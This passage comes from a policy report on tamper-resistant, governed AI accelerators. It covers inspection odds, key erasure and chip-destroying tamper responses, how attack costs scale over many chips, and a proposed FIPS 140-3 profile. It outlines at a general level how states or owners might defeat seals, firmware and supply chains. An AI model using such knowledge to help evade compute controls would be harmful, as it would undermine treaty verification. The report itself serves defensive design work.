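Suppose the owner has 100,000 accelerators and inspectors examine 300. If the owner has altered 1,000, the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If they miss half of the broken seals they examine, the chance is still about 78 percent. But if the owner has altered only ten chips, the chance is 3 percent even if they notice every broken seal.

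Random inspection is therefore much better at catching an owner who evades limits on thousands of chips than one who opens a few to steal a model. It also depends on inspectors having access to the altered chips, which Petrie and Aarne warn an owner might report as lost.

Ordinary hardware failures would make such excuses more believable. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. A regulator would need to account for every failed or missing chip, and might require owners to hand in the broken ones. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each chip could send frequent signals that all is well, so that inspectors could investigate any chip that stopped sending them.

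They estimate that adapting existing methods such as seals, locks and cameras to AI data centers would take two to ten person-years. They recommend that outside experts try to defeat the adapted methods, since people have reportedly defeated some seals used in nuclear monitoring.

Inspection has little value against an owner who no longer cares about getting caught. A country that left an AI treaty could expel the inspectors and break every seal in its data centers. Petrie and Aarne therefore distinguish covert attackers, whom tamper evidence may deter, from overt attackers, who require a tamper response that disables the chip. Only Level 4 requires such a response for a sealed module with several chips.

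### What erasing the keys achieves

A chip that has erased its keys may still be able to do arithmetic. This matters little for a hardware security module, since its keys were the valuable part. For a governed accelerator, the effect depends on the purpose of the rules:

| Purpose | What erasure achieves | What else the chip or regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | The chip can no longer sign in its own name | Someone has to notice the silence and investigate |
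| Protecting model weights | Encrypted weights become unreadable | The chip must also erase any unencrypted weights in its memory |
| Usage limits | Nothing, unless the chip needs the erased key to run | The chip has to stop permanently |

One solution is to design the device so that it needs a key to operate, as IBM does with the 4770. O'Gara and colleagues suggest the same for GPUs, where the tamper response would delete a key that the chip needs to boot.

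A running accelerator might not need that key again until it restarts, so an owner could leave it powered on and keep using it for weeks. The tamper response would have to halt the chip as well as erase the key.

Petrie and Aarne see a more serious weakness if the key protects only the accelerator's firmware. All chips of one model can run the same firmware, so an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy might use it to revive every disabled chip of that model. One dishonest employee at the manufacturer could leak it. The attacker would still have to make the chip accept the copy, but could take as long as necessary, because the chip would already have lost its secrets.

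The chip could instead erase data that differs from one unit to the next. O'Gara and colleagues mention the calibration constants that a chip's external connections need to work properly. Constants leaked from one chip would be of limited use on another, although an attacker who learned the factory's tuning procedure might be able to measure them again.

The most reliable response would be to destroy part of the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do it:

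- Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through critical circuits. A maker could add these without changing the main die.
- Thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny switches that close permanently under high voltage, could disable circuits throughout the chip. The chip's designers would have to build them in.
- A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy part of the chip's surface. This is the most experimental option.

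The 2024 flexHEG memo suggests a version of the last option in which losing power would trigger the destruction, so an attacker could not disable it by draining the battery. However, a battery that ran down in a warehouse would also destroy the chip. FIPS 140-3 does not require physical destruction, and the owner would have good reason to object to it, because nobody could restore the chip after a false alarm.

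### Whether one broken chip matters

If every accelerator of a given model contained the same secret, an attacker who opened one could defeat them all. If each had its own secret, the attacker would have to repeat the work for each one. The physical security level is the same in both cases, so a regulator can't use it to judge how far the damage from one successful attack would spread.

The attacker's cost can be split into the research needed to find an attack and the expense of repeating it. Let R be the research cost, c the cost of each attempt, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and v the value of a chip destroyed by a failed attempt. The expected cost of unlocking n chips is then

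R + nc/p + nv(1/p − 1)

For illustration, suppose the research costs $20 million, each attempt costs $5,000 and each chip is worth $30,000:

| Chips to unlock | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | About $20 million |
| 10,000 | 90% | About $109 million |
| 10,000 | 50% | $420 million |

Ten thousand of these chips would cost $300 million. A tamper response that defeated half of attempts would therefore make the attack more expensive than the chips, even though the attacker could reliably open a single chip after a few tries. If the chips shared a secret, the cost of the attack would fall back to about $20 million.

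Ansari argues that physical attacks do not scale, because altering thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a highly capable attacker. Petrie and Aarne are less confident, because they think a state that openly broke a treaty might assign thousands of experts to the problem and set up a systematic process for disabling the protection. They disagree with Ansari largely about the cost and success rate of each attempt, which are not included in a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

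Unique keys also don't always help. An attacker who wants model weights may need only one chip that has them. In the encrypted network that Petrie and Aarne propose, each accelerator shares a session key with every accelerator it sends data to, so an attacker who broke into one could read or forge messages from those that send to it. A flaw in the license-checking firmware could affect every chip without any physical attack, even if each has its own keys.

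### What an AI-specific profile could keep and add

A profile is a set of requirements that adapts a general standard to one kind of product. A profile for governed accelerators could reuse much of FIPS 140-3, including its accredited laboratories. The additions below follow from the problems above and from gaps in the existing tests:

| Area | Keep from FIPS 140-3 | Add for governed accelerators |
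|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A declared perimeter around the module | Meters, limits and the circuits that enforce them must be inside |
| Roles | Authentication of operators | The owner can run the chip but cannot reset or replace its rules |
| Physical barrier | The Level 3 or Level 4 requirements | Tests at full computing load and after repeated heating and cooling |
| Voltage and faults | Environmental failure protection and Level 4 fault protection | Short voltage pulses during license checks and metering |
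| Non-invasive attacks | The existing security area | Compulsory tests with approved metrics |
| Zeroization | Immediate erasure | An immediate halt and a permanently disabled state |
| Tamper evidence | Visible damage and numbered seals | Inspectors independent of the owner, and a record of missing chips |
| Keys | Rules for generating and storing them | A different secret in each chip |

The profile would also need attack scoring, as in Common Criteria. Its scoring for smart cards already separates the effort of developing an attack from the effort of repeating it, the distinction that matters for a large stock of accelerators. A laboratory could attack a few dozen samples and report how many it destroyed, how long each attempt took and whether the attempts got faster with practice.

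The profile should drop the credit that Common Criteria gives for keeping a design secret. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be open to outside audit, partly so that rival countries can check it for backdoors. Even if the design were secret, an owner with thousands of chips could learn much of it. The laboratory should therefore assume that the attacker knows how the protection works.

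Ansari's three groups of attackers could be a starting point for the ratings. Companies would mostly look for flaws in firmware and license checks. Well-funded groups outside government could also measure power consumption or use voltage pulses. States could cut into chips and rewire them, or compromise the supply chain so that every chip left the factory with a hidden weakness.

Supply-chain attacks are especially difficult for a certification scheme to rule out, because the samples sent to the laboratory might be clean. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing physical scans of randomly selected chips with a published design. They also note that states subject to a treaty might help design the hardware and could introduce subtle weaknesses. Such states might not accept certificates from a program run by the United States and Canada, or test reports they were not allowed to read. An international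 version would probably need laboratories and reviewers from several countries.

Probably no laboratory could currently certify an accelerator as resistant to attack by states. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether a state could get through the best enclosures. By 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, though they found the cost per device hard to estimate. They suggest that governments with access to classified research may be better placed to judge stronger designs. A profile could still set a minimum attack cost per chip and have government specialists test whether chips meet it, but a rival state would have little reason to trust the result unless its own specialists could attack the same hardware.
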